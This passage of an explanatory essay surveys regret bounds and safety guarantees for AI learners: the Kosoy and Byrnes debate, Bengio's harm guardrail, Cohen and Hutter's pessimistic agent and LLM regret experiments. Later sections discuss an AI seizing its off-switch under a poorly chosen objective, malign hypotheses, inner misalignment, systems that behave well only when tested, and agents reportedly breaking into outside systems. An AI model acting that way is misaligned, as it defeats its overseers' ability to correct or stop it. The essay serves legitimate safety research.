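The protocol needs less from the user than Kosoy's earlier proposals, in which an advisor had to avoid traps almost perfectly, but the user's estimates of short-term risk must be accurate. Suppose she reports a 1 percent risk for the next hour when the true risk is 10 percent. The risk with the best of five samples could then be as high as 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. In the example where the AI acts, it expects to raise her chance of success from 29.7 to at least 33.3 percent. Her true chance is 27 percent if she works alone and could be as low as 20.7 percent with the AI, so the AI could make things worse while appearing to satisfy the principle.

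The user's later reports can also be wrong. An action might make her more optimistic by impairing her judgment, for instance by getting her drunk. Kosoy counts any such corruption of the user or her reports as a failure, so the 1 percent has to include this risk. The AI's predictions can also contain errors, but Byrnes notes that the proof still works if the size of those errors has a known limit.

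Honest misjudgments are harder to deal with. In chess, a computer might choose moves that look good to a human player but work for reasons the player has misunderstood. One critic worried that a powerful AI could use a series of such steps to reach a goal of its own. Kosoy replied that in each short period of this protocol, the AI aims only for the position that the user will judge best at the end of that period, not for a distant goal. Repeating this could produce much better chess than the user's, though weaker than an unrestricted program's.

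This answer relies heavily on the user's judgments. Running the AI is reasonable from her point of view, because she can only decide by what she believes. Whether it is safe depends on how accurate those beliefs are, including in situations she would never have reached alone, such as the surgeon's half-finished operation.

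## Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

Posterior sampling and Kosoy's delegating agent have bounds that assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. A hypothesis is true only if it gives the right probability for every observation after every history of actions and observations, so one that is wrong only about a rare side effect is false.

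### Why the truth is not on the list

As Byrnes points out in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, an exact model of the universe would have to include the atoms of the computer that runs the learner, so the computer would have to hold a complete model of itself and everything else. Appel and Kosoy add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that the physical world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can perform.

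Another agent can also ensure that none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. Suppose a learner forecasts a sequence of bits, and someone with a copy of its program always produces the bit that the learner considers less likely. The learner gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 0.693 nats per round and at least 6.93 nats in ten rounds. If a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000 described this opponent exactly, the learner's total loss could never exceed ln 1000, or 6.91 nats. So the learner has no such hypothesis. A smaller prior only delays the contradiction. With a prior of one in a million, it occurs in the twentieth round.

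*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this difficulty called the grain of truth problem. Two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself. If both players use such a strategy, each faces an opponent outside the class it assumed. Researchers have made some progress, but finding a natural and general class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members is still an open problem.

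### A learner that stays wrong about harm

Suppose a learner studies the records of patients who took a drug. Each record shows whether a routine blood reading was high and whether the drug injured the patient. The reading and the injury are independent. The learner has two hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/2, and neither is true.

| | High reading | Injury | Expected log loss over 1,000 records |
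|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 90% | 10% | 650 |
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 1% | 795 |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 10% | 1,018 |

Hypothesis B has the right injury rate, but it predicts the blood reading so poorly that hypothesis A, despite its wrong injury rate, fits the records better overall. Each record shifts the evidence toward A by 0.22 nats on average. After 100 records, the odds in favor of A are typically billions to one, and the learner estimates the risk of injury at 1 percent. A hospital that accepts risks of up to 5 percent would approve the drug, expecting 10 injuries among the next 1,000 patients, but about 100 would occur. More records of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of A.

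The log-loss bound still holds, because its proof does not assume that any hypothesis is true. The learner's total log loss is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) higher than A's, so it does nearly as well as its best hypothesis. But the bound is on the loss for the whole record, and most of the difference between A and B comes from the blood reading. Over 1,000 records, the learner's loss is about 144 nats higher than that of the true distribution, and this gap keeps growing. The earlier limit on the number of badly wrong forecasts no longer applies.

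### A bound on the harm of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail looks for a theory (the paper's term for a hypothesis) that fits the data reasonably well and gives the action a relatively high chance of causing harm. The system may act if even that theory puts the risk below a threshold.

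Their first theorem covers independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. The list of theories must be finite or countable, all the theories must differ, and the true one must have a positive prior. The probability of the true theory then goes to 1, so from some round onward it is the most probable theory on the list. For each proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of two numbers, the theory's current probability and the chance of harm it gives the action. Write p and h for these numbers under the true theory, and q and g under the theory picked. By the choice of theory, qg ≥ ph. Once the true theory is the most probable, p ≥ q, so

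pg ≥ qg ≥ ph.

Dividing by p gives g ≥ h, so the cautious theory does not underestimate the risk. However, the theorem does not specify the round from which this holds.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later. The second theorem allows for this. If the true theory has prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its current probability never falls below δw. This holds because the inverse of the true theory's probability does not rise on average when that theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a 1 percent chance of ever rising a hundredfold.

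The guardrail can therefore drop very improbable theories. Choose a number α below δw, and keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every action,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 1 percent, α must be below 1 in 100,000. A theory with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can then block an action on its own, so the guardrail may reject many harmless actions.

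The theorem can also help prevent tampering with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so for a small enough α the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

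### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its "yes" features that count toward reward, and the agent has to learn which features count. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible set of features that count. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 actions, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

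With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all the theories. The guardrail based on the first theorem was about as cautious as one with a low α, although the data were not independent.

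The second theorem gives little assurance for most of these settings. At α = 0.0001 and a prior of 1/1024, it guarantees a probability of about 90 percent that the estimate is high enough, and for α above about 0.001 it guarantees nothing. In a separate test with random actions and no explosions, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem requires, mostly because of the less dangerous actions. But when an action had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low if α was large.

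### How this differs from a regret bound

The guardrail limits the harm of an action without comparing the action with a competitor, so nobody has to show that a competitor is safe. However, it does not guarantee usefulness, since a guardrail that rejects every action satisfies the theorem. A regret bound on a score that includes useful work would count the missed opportunities as regret.

The risk limit for each action also has to be very low to keep the total risk low. In the bandit experiment, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk threshold was 10 percent. Twenty-five actions with a 10 percent risk each have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion. If the threshold is C and the system takes T actions, the total chance of harm is at most δ + TC. Keeping this bound to 2 percent over a million actions, with δ at 1 percent, requires a threshold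 of one in 100 million. The δ term does not grow with the number of actions because the theorem covers all rounds at once.

### If the true theory has no prior weight

Both theorems require the true theory to have a positive prior. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that if this condition fails, the bound guarantees nothing, not even approximately. It adds that nobody can check the condition independently, because showing that the list contains an accurate theory of harm would already solve much of the safety problem.

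The drug example supports the first point. With α at 1 in 100,000, the guardrail typically drops hypothesis B after about 50 records. It then reports a 1 percent risk of injury when the true risk is 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the probabilities still concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the closest is hypothesis A, which is badly wrong about harm.

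The learner may also never settle on a theory. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an action causes harm, and the learner considers only two theories, that harm occurs 60 percent of the time and that it occurs 40 percent of the time. Each harm multiplies the odds in favor of the 60 percent theory by 1.5, and each toss without harm divides them by 1.5. When one outcome has occurred 12 more times than the other, which is a typical gap after 144 tosses, the learner is more than 99 percent sure of one theory. If the tosses continue forever, the gap keeps reversing, and the learner becomes nearly certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often.

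The guardrail can still work without an exactly true hypothesis if it keeps one that predicts at least as much harm as the truth does. In the drug example, a third hypothesis with a 90 percent chance of a high reading and a 15 percent chance of injury would soon overtake A, and the guardrail would then overestimate the risk. But the theorems do not guarantee that the list includes such a hypothesis.

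In an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger. A false hypothesis that predicts too much harm only makes the system more cautious, but a missing one can make it confidently wrong. A neural network trained to propose hypotheses will rarely propose the ones it wrongly considers improbable, so sampling from it doesn't reveal what is missing. He suggests searching more widely and including the theories in the scientific literature, so that the system would miss only theories that people have missed too. He and his co-authors later listed theories that explain only part of the data as an open problem.

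### Planning for the worst of the leading hypotheses

A guardrail only rejects actions that some other system proposes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent's own planning. Their agent has a list of world-models and can ask a mentor to act. In each round, it decides as follows:

1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number just below 1.
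2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward under any of these models. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, using the current probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would earn.
4. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

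In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to pick the larger reward more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, imagine a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The data cannot count against this model before E happens, because until then it makes exactly the same predictions as the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model among its leading ones and gives any plan that immediately causes E a value of zero. It then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

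(1 − β) / (prior of the model in which E ends all reward).

The theorem covers every event E that a program can recognize within the computing limits set for the agent's world-models, and nobody has to tell the agent what E is. But if the mentor causes E once, the protection against E ends.

If the model in which E ends all reward has a prior of one in a million, reducing the chance to 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. The agent then has to plan for nearly every model it has not ruled out. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which would in practice give the true model much more weight before the agent takes over.

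These proofs also assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter note that a list of essentially all computable world-models would make the assumption harmless, but they present no practical algorithm for such an agent. A practical version would need a much shorter list. The agent's performance guarantee is also weaker than a regret bound, because it describes only performance in the limit of an endless run.

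### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, gives learners hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open, as scientific theories often do. Conservation of energy, for example, doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and as Byrnes notes, nobody rejects it for that reason.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. In Kosoy's example, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences in which every odd-numbered bit is zero. The set allows every pattern of even-numbered bits, even patterns that no computer could produce, so the learner needs no prior over the even-numbered bits.

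In the drug example, "the drug injures 10 percent of patients" becomes the set of all distributions with that injury rate, whatever the blood readings. A set can also leave room for error, such as an injury rate between 8 and 12 percent. Several such hypotheses can be true at once. At least one must still be true in what it claims, but it no longer has to describe the whole world.

Appel and Kosoy show how to learn from such hypotheses with an algorithm that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's forecast. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average whenever the forecast is far from every distribution in the hypothesis's set. The error in a round is the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the nearest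 distribution in that set. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the total error is limited. With N hypotheses, it is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

The two drug hypotheses can be split into four partial ones, two that give only an injury rate (1 or 10 percent) and two that give only a rate of high readings (50 or 90 percent). For δ = 1 percent, the learner's total error is then at most ln 800, or about 6.7. Each forecast that puts the risk of injury at 1 percent or less, when the true risk is 10 percent, adds at least 0.0244 to that total, so the learner can make at most about 273 such forecasts, however long the run. The Bayesian learner in the earlier example makes them forever. In this small example, the designer could also have added the missing combination of rates to the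 Bayesian learner's list. But the limit for partial hypotheses would hold even if the blood readings followed no fixed pattern and nobody could list the possibilities.

### Regret against a guaranteed reward

A partial hypothesis does not determine an action's expected reward, so Appel and Kosoy use the worst case. For a hypothesis M and an action a, let v(M, a) be the lowest expected reward under any distribution that M allows for a. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret over T rounds is

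T × max over a of v(M, a) − the learner's expected total reward,

for the worst environment consistent with M. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set in each round and may react to everything that has happened so far. The competitor knows M but not what the environment will pick, and receives only the reward that M guarantees.

For example, suppose a true hypothesis allows an average reward of 0.6 to 0.9 for one route to work and 0.3 to 1 for another. The competitor gets 0.6 per round. A learner that always takes the first route and averages 0.7 has negative regret, even if the second route would have given 1 every round. But if another true hypothesis guarantees more for the second route, a learner with low regret against every hypothesis must come close to that guarantee too.

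The main theorem of Appel and Kosoy concerns an algorithm that combines a forecaster, such as the betting market, with a rule for choosing actions. In each round, the rule picks action probabilities that limit regret under the hypotheses that the data cannot yet distinguish from the forecast. The result is

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + O + 2Tδ, where ε = √(I/T).

Here I is the limit on the forecaster's total error, and O is the limit on how much it overestimates rewards over the run. Both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. D(ε), the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much regret per round can remain under hypotheses whose average squared distance from the forecast is about ε² or less. D(ε) is large if many different actions could be best under nearly identical forecasts.

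Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, δ is 1/1000, and D(ε) equals ε. For the betting-market forecaster, I is about 14.5 and O is about 5,400, so the regret bound is about 7,600 + 5,400 + 2,000 = 15,000. This is 1.5 percent of the highest possible reward.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theorem to MDPs in which the environment can choose the transition probabilities from a set. Their regret bound over T episodes grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, improving on the best earlier bound, which grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

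To get a safety guarantee, suppose each round causes at most one injury, and define the reward as 1 minus the number of injuries. If a true hypothesis implies that some action causes injury at most 1 percent of the time, the learner's expected injuries over a million rounds are at most 25,000, which is 10,000 from the 1 percent rate plus 15,000 from the regret bound. A partial hypothesis can leave much else about the world unspecified, but it must limit injuries. Otherwise, its worst case is an injury in every round, and the guarantee is empty.

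The framework doesn't remove the problem of traps either. A hypothesis allows the same set of distributions for an action in every round, whatever happened before. If one mistake can reduce all later rewards to zero, any true hypothesis must allow zero reward for every action from the start. The competitor is then guaranteed only zero reward, so a learner that makes that mistake has no regret.

### An efficient algorithm for a special case

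Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. In their setting, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome, and the environment may draw the outcome from any distribution that satisfies them.

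The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has learned are possible. It picks the action with the best worst-case score, treating outcomes outside the ellipsoid as less plausible. It repeats this action until the average result is clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to account for it and picks again. The number of enlargements grows only as ln T. Regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

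Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all lists of probabilities for a fixed number of possibilities) or if the actions form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). In these cases, it is hard to find the best action even when the true hypothesis is known. In another case, learning is hard even though finding that action is easy.

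### Too weak to model the user

Partial hypotheses may not be enough when they leave out what the user wants. Kosoy has considered regret bounds for an AI that learns its user's beliefs and preferences by asking questions. If the AI's hypotheses include an accurate model of the user, such a bound could show that the AI acts well by the user's standards. But she warned that if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing. An AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might then act on the beliefs it has captured and miss the ones that would have ruled out a disastrous action.

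Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement that would have to hold even without an accurate model of the user. It compares two plans, given an event that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. In the first plan, a safe baseline policy is in charge until the event, and in the second, the AI is. After the event, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. The AI's dangerousness is the expected value of the first plan minus that of the second, so values of 0.90 and 0.87 give a dangerousness of 0.03. Dangerousness has to be low for every choice of event, which rules out an AI that does no immediate damage but destroys opportunities that a better system could have used later.

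An AI might meet this requirement by testing its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. If it gets 300 out of 300 right, its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever its prior. If its predictions fail the test, it can follow the baseline policy. Kosoy also noted that this approach might fail if people can give reliable answers only after hearing arguments on both sides. The AI would then have to know that no further rebuttal could change the user's mind, which no finite number of tests can prove in the worst case.

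## Does low regret rule out dangerous behavior?

A capable AI system might deceive its developers, tamper with its reward or stop people from switching it off. Proofs of regret bounds almost never mention such behavior. Kosoy thinks a bound can rule it out anyway, because a system that behaved this way would have high regret. Byrnes doubts that anyone will be able to prove a bound for a highly capable system without dealing with these dangers directly.

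### The off-switch argument

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes sets out the indirect argument for the case of an AI system's off-switch:

1. If the system seized control of its off-switch, it would score badly on its objective.
2. A regret bound proves that the system will score well.
3. Therefore, the system will not seize control of its off-switch.

The same argument would cover any other behavior that lowers the score, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

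The argument limits the probability of dangerous behavior. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 rounds with scores between 0 and 1, and a theorem limits expected regret against the best possible algorithm to 100. Suppose also that seizing the switch lowers the expected score by at least 5,000. The system cannot make up this loss elsewhere, because no algorithm has a higher expected score than the best possible one. The probability of seizing the switch times 5,000 is therefore at most 100, so the probability is at most 2 percent.

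But if the system seizes the switch with only 100 rounds left, it can lose at most 100 points, so the theorem allows it to seize the switch in every run. To prevent this, the objective would also have to count damage that occurs after the run ends.

With a badly chosen objective, low regret makes a system more likely to seize control of its off switch. Suppose the system earns 1 point per round while it is running, a full run lasts 10,000 rounds, and there is a 10 percent chance that people will switch it off halfway through. The system then loses 500 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and none if it seizes it. A regret of at most 100 therefore implies that the system seizes the switch in at least 80 percent of runs.

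### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes accepts that a good objective could satisfy the first premise. In Kosoy's timeline protocol, for example, an AI predicts what the user will do and how she will later judge her chances. He thinks the protocol would be safe if both predictions were accurate and the AI couldn't affect the world in any other way. But he finds the off-switch argument suspiciously easy. Whenever he considers an algorithm that might reach human-level intelligence, he concludes that it would be very hard to prove the algorithm will let people correct it or shut it down.

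He suspects that the second premise hides the difficulty. One of his examples is an ontological crisis, in which a system's understanding of the world changes so much that its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose that, in some class of advanced systems, only those with a special feature can survive such a crisis, and the rest score badly. Then a regret bound can be proved only for the systems with the feature, not for the whole class, and anyone proving it has to explain how the feature works.

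His main concern is inner alignment, meaning that a system's internal goal matches the objective its designers score it on. A mismatch could arise in two ways. Training might produce a neural network that plans toward a goal of its own because pursuing that goal happened to score well in training. Or engineers might build the planner themselves but have to define its goal using concepts the system learns from data, and get the connection wrong.

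A simple Bayesian learner, which only adjusts the probabilities on a list of hypotheses, seems unable to form internal goals, but Byrnes expects such learners to remain far below human level. To predict what a researcher will write next, an AI may have to have the same original idea first. He thinks this requires trying out lines of thought and learning which ones work, much as a player learns a video game. An AI that helps someone invent microscopes might notice a connection between lenses and an area of mathematics, make learning that area a temporary goal, and plan how to study it. A system that plans this way might also conclude that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off.

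If the system then seized the switch and scored badly, any theorem that guaranteed it a high score would be false. Byrnes's claim is therefore that attempts to prove the bound for planning systems will fail until researchers understand the systems' goals, not that a system with a valid bound of the right kind could still be dangerous.

### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy compares regret bounds to proofs in cryptography. Cryptographers assume, for example, that some function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and prove that a protocol based on it is secure. They don't have to list possible attacks, because the proof covers every attack within the model. She argues that such proofs still take a lot of work to find and depend on assumptions that nobody can prove.

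Cryptographers trust those assumptions partly because many people have tried and failed to break them. The assumptions behind current regret bounds, such as an advisor who never enters a trap, have weaker support. Kosoy starts with assumptions strong enough for a proof and then relaxes them, as she did with her requirements for advisors. She also uses the dangers that Byrnes lists to check whether she has assumed a problem away in a model.

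Byrnes thinks Kosoy has a particular class of algorithms in mind, roughly those that update probabilities on a list of hypotheses. Kosoy denies this and says she is studying a class of requirements, which any algorithm might satisfy. Hedge's regret bound, for example, can be proved without analyzing internal goals. Its experts can be any programs, including ones that plan to mislead it, because the proof uses only the size of the losses. But Hedge's own weights are a simple table that the experts can't directly change, whereas in the systems Byrnes worries about, the planning happens inside the learner.

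Kosoy agrees that a capable AI needs to learn which thoughts are worth pursuing. She says she is trying to formalize this in a setting she calls Turing RL, and that this need does not invalidate her approach.

### Malign hypotheses

Kosoy also rejects the claim that Bayesian learners have no inner alignment problem. She thinks the problem takes the form of malign hypotheses in the prior. A malign hypothesis predicts well until a false prediction would do serious harm. It might describe a world in which an agent controls what the learner observes and wants to mislead it.

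Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000 and a malign one has a prior of 1/10. Both make the same predictions until a round in which the malign one predicts that an action is perfectly safe when it is certain to cause disaster. Earlier data can't distinguish them, so even if that round comes after a million others, the malign hypothesis is still 100 times as probable as the true one. If the evidence has eliminated all other hypotheses, the learner then puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 101.

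This error adds 4.6 nats to the learner's log loss. The learner had already incurred 2.3 nats while eliminating the other hypotheses, so its total is 6.9 nats, exactly the limit when the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000. The learner has therefore made the one error that matters without violating the bound on prediction errors.

A bound on an agent's actions can cover this case if the agent is cautious. Kosoy's delegating agent acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. The true hypothesis still has a probability of about 1 percent on the critical day. If the agent discards only hypotheses below 0.01 percent, it keeps the true one and lets the advisor decide. This protection requires a list of hypotheses with their probabilities, but training a neural network usually produces a single network with no such list.

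### What each side would have to show

To prove his point, Byrnes would have to show that any system able to invent new concepts must plan while it learns, and that no proof can treat this planning as a black box. His evidence is suggestive at best. Of the two most intelligent kinds of algorithm he knows, brains plan while they learn and deep neural networks might. He would be wrong if someone proved a useful bound for such a learner without analyzing its goals.

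Kosoy would need a proof of that kind for an algorithm that people can run in practice, under assumptions they have good reason to believe. The proof would have to allow for malign hypotheses, and its bound would have to be small when measured in harm. The known results, including Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm for a special case, fall well short.

### Outputs that the proof does not cover

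A regret bound for an AI system usually concerns only its intended output, such as the text it sends to a screen. The system may also have unintended outputs. It might exploit a flaw in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or use the computer's memory to produce radio signals. Such outputs make it difficult to satisfy the last of the five premises, that the bound covers everything the system does.

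As Byrnes reports, Kosoy suggests that developers could in principle solve this problem with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developers would encrypt the system's program and inputs, the computer would run the encrypted program, and someone with the key would decrypt only the result and pass it to the intended output. The machine would handle only encrypted data, so the program couldn't use the machine's memory or circuits to send a message of its choice.

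Homomorphic encryption is extremely slow. If it slowed a system by a factor of 10,000, a computation that normally takes an hour would take almost 14 months, and developers would be tempted to do without it.

Encryption also does not protect against harm through a system's intended output. A persuasive message would reach the user unchanged. If developers let a system run commands on other computers, those commands are part of its intended output, and the objective has to account for the harm they do. In 2026, developers reported that AI agents had acted on outside systems during tests, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

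### Deep learning and the unknown prior

Most capable AI systems are neural networks. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kosoy argues that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards, satisfies a Bayesian regret bound. She thinks any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes as its horizon grows, relative to some natural prior. For deep networks, nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how quickly regret falls. She cites one promising lead, a proof that three-layer networks can learn anything a similar network with smoother components could express.

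Even if this is right, it cannot yet support a safety guarantee. Converting a bound on Bayesian regret into a bound for the real environment requires dividing by that environment's prior probability, which is unknown here. Without a convergence rate, we can't tell whether regret becomes small after a thousand rounds or after 10¹⁶.

The prior would also have to exclude many environments with traps, because no agent without an advisor can guarantee low regret in both mirror-image environments. A bound that holds only because the prior excludes traps would not show that a network avoids traps.

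### Measuring the regret of language models

Researchers can measure a network's regret even when they cannot prove a bound. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and other language models choose repeatedly between two actions with losses from 0 to 10. Before each choice, the prompt listed the losses of both actions in all earlier rounds. The model then gave a probability for each action. The prompt did not mention regret or explain how to use the history.

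The losses were random, rose or fell steadily, or went up and down in cycles. In most of these tests, regret appeared to grow sublinearly, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than two standard algorithms, FTRL (here a form of Hedge) and FTPL, which adds random noise to past losses and picks the action with the lowest total.

In 500-round runs, Park and colleagues kept the prompts short by giving GPT-4o only the total past loss of each action. They then estimated the power of T at which regret grew.

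| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Cycles | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every number is below 1, which suggests sublinear growth, although GPT-4o's estimate for the steady trend was not statistically significant. The algorithms differ widely in the first row. If these rates continued, a run ten times as long would cut FTRL's average regret by 60 percent but GPT-4o's by only 29 percent.

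No finite test can show that regret stays sublinear. Park and colleagues estimated the growth rate of regret and checked whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds. A learner whose total regret after t rounds is 1 + 0.1t would pass both tests, because its average regret falls in every round and its estimated growth rate is slightly below 1. But its average regret never drops below 0.1, so its total regret grows linearly.

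### Failures against an adaptive opponent

Park and colleagues also looked for losses that would make the models fail. When the better action alternated, GPT-4 recognized the pattern and had low regret. They then added noise to the alternating losses. In another experiment, after the model stated its probabilities, they gave the more likely action a loss of 10 and the other a loss of zero. In both cases, their tests could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

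In the second test, a learner that always puts all its probability on one action loses 10 in every round. The two actions' losses add up to 10 per round, so the better action averages a loss of at most 5, and the learner's regret over 500 rounds is at least 2,500. Hedge's regret bound for the same run is about 132, because Hedge spreads its probability over both actions when their total losses are close.

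Measured regret shows how a system performed in the tested situations and is evidence about similar ones. But the models had low regret on random losses and still failed against an adaptive opponent. Similarly, a system that can recognize tests could behave well in them and badly afterward. A regret bound would cover every situation that meets its assumptions, including untested ones.

The format of the information a model receives can also change its regret. In one sequence, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had negative regret when it was given the full history but much higher regret when it was given only totals.

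Park and colleagues also had language models play six well-known types of game and 100 randomly generated ones with three or four players. Regret was sublinear in most cases and often lower than that of the standard algorithms. The six included the prisoner's dilemma, where low standard regret means defecting almost all the time, so low regret in that game isn't evidence of desirable behavior.

### Explanations and actions

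A model that explains the right strategy may not follow it, which *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes as a gap between knowing and doing. The paper tested Gemma2 27B, a Google language model, on bandit problems where it had to explain its reasoning before acting. The explanation was correct 87 percent of the time. In 58 percent of those cases, the model still chose the most promising action among those it had already tried, when the strategy called for a different one. Someone who read only the explanations would have overestimated how well the model explores.

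Larger models do not always have lower regret. In *TextBandit* (2025), which presents bandit problems entirely in words, Qwen3-4B's regret fell quickly, while the larger Qwen3-8B's regret stayed high.

Reinforcement learning on self-generated reasoning lowered regret in Gemma2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune a model repeatedly on low-regret sequences of decisions.

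### Transformers with proven bounds

Researchers can prove bounds for some transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, when they choose the network's weights or restrict how it works. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker who uses a network's predictions of an opponent's next move. If the decision-maker always plays the best response to the prediction, an opponent who knows the network can cause linear regret. Choosing at random, with better responses more likely, can prevent this. For example, if the network predicts each move in proportion to how often the opponent has made it, the decision-maker behaves almost like Hedge and has a similar regret bound.

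Mohri and colleagues also show that a predictor with access to the whole history can get sublinear regret after a tiny change to the probabilities it assigns to whole sequences, but this is not always possible for a predictor that uses only the most recent moves. If the modified predictor uses k more moves than the original, its regret per round is at most order 1/√k. With k = 10,000 and constants set to 1, the bound is 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. The bound on total regret keeps growing linearly because the predictor's memory is fixed.

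Another approach is to build a known algorithm into the network. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives exact weights for a two-layer transformer that runs the weighted majority algorithm. The transformer stores a number for each expert in an internal memory and updates these numbers after every round. In an idealized version, its output matches the algorithm's exactly, so the algorithm's regret bound applies to the network too. A realistic version can match the algorithm's output as closely as desired over any fixed number of rounds.

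They also trained a small transformer with this kind of memory instead of setting its weights by hand. They trained it on runs of up to 200 rounds with four experts, each correct between 30 and 90 percent of the time. The table shows its regret after 1,000 rounds.

| Learner | Regret |
|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | −27.9 |
| Trained transformer with numerical memory | −21.1 |
| Weighted majority algorithm | 4.9 |
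| Same transformer, with memory limited to one word | 146.1 |

The trained transformer did better than the algorithm with the proven bound. Like the Bayesian learner, it could reverse the advice of experts who were usually wrong. But the guarantee for the hand-built network does not apply to the trained transformer, because the proof depends on the hand-built network's exact weights. Anand and colleagues warn that good results in these controlled tasks do not show that a deployed system will adapt safely. They add that a numerical memory may be harder to monitor than written reasoning.

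They gave the same task to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Without notes, the model had regret close to that of simple rules such as following the majority. When it could write itself a short note after each round, it tracked how often each expert had been right, and its regret fell considerably.

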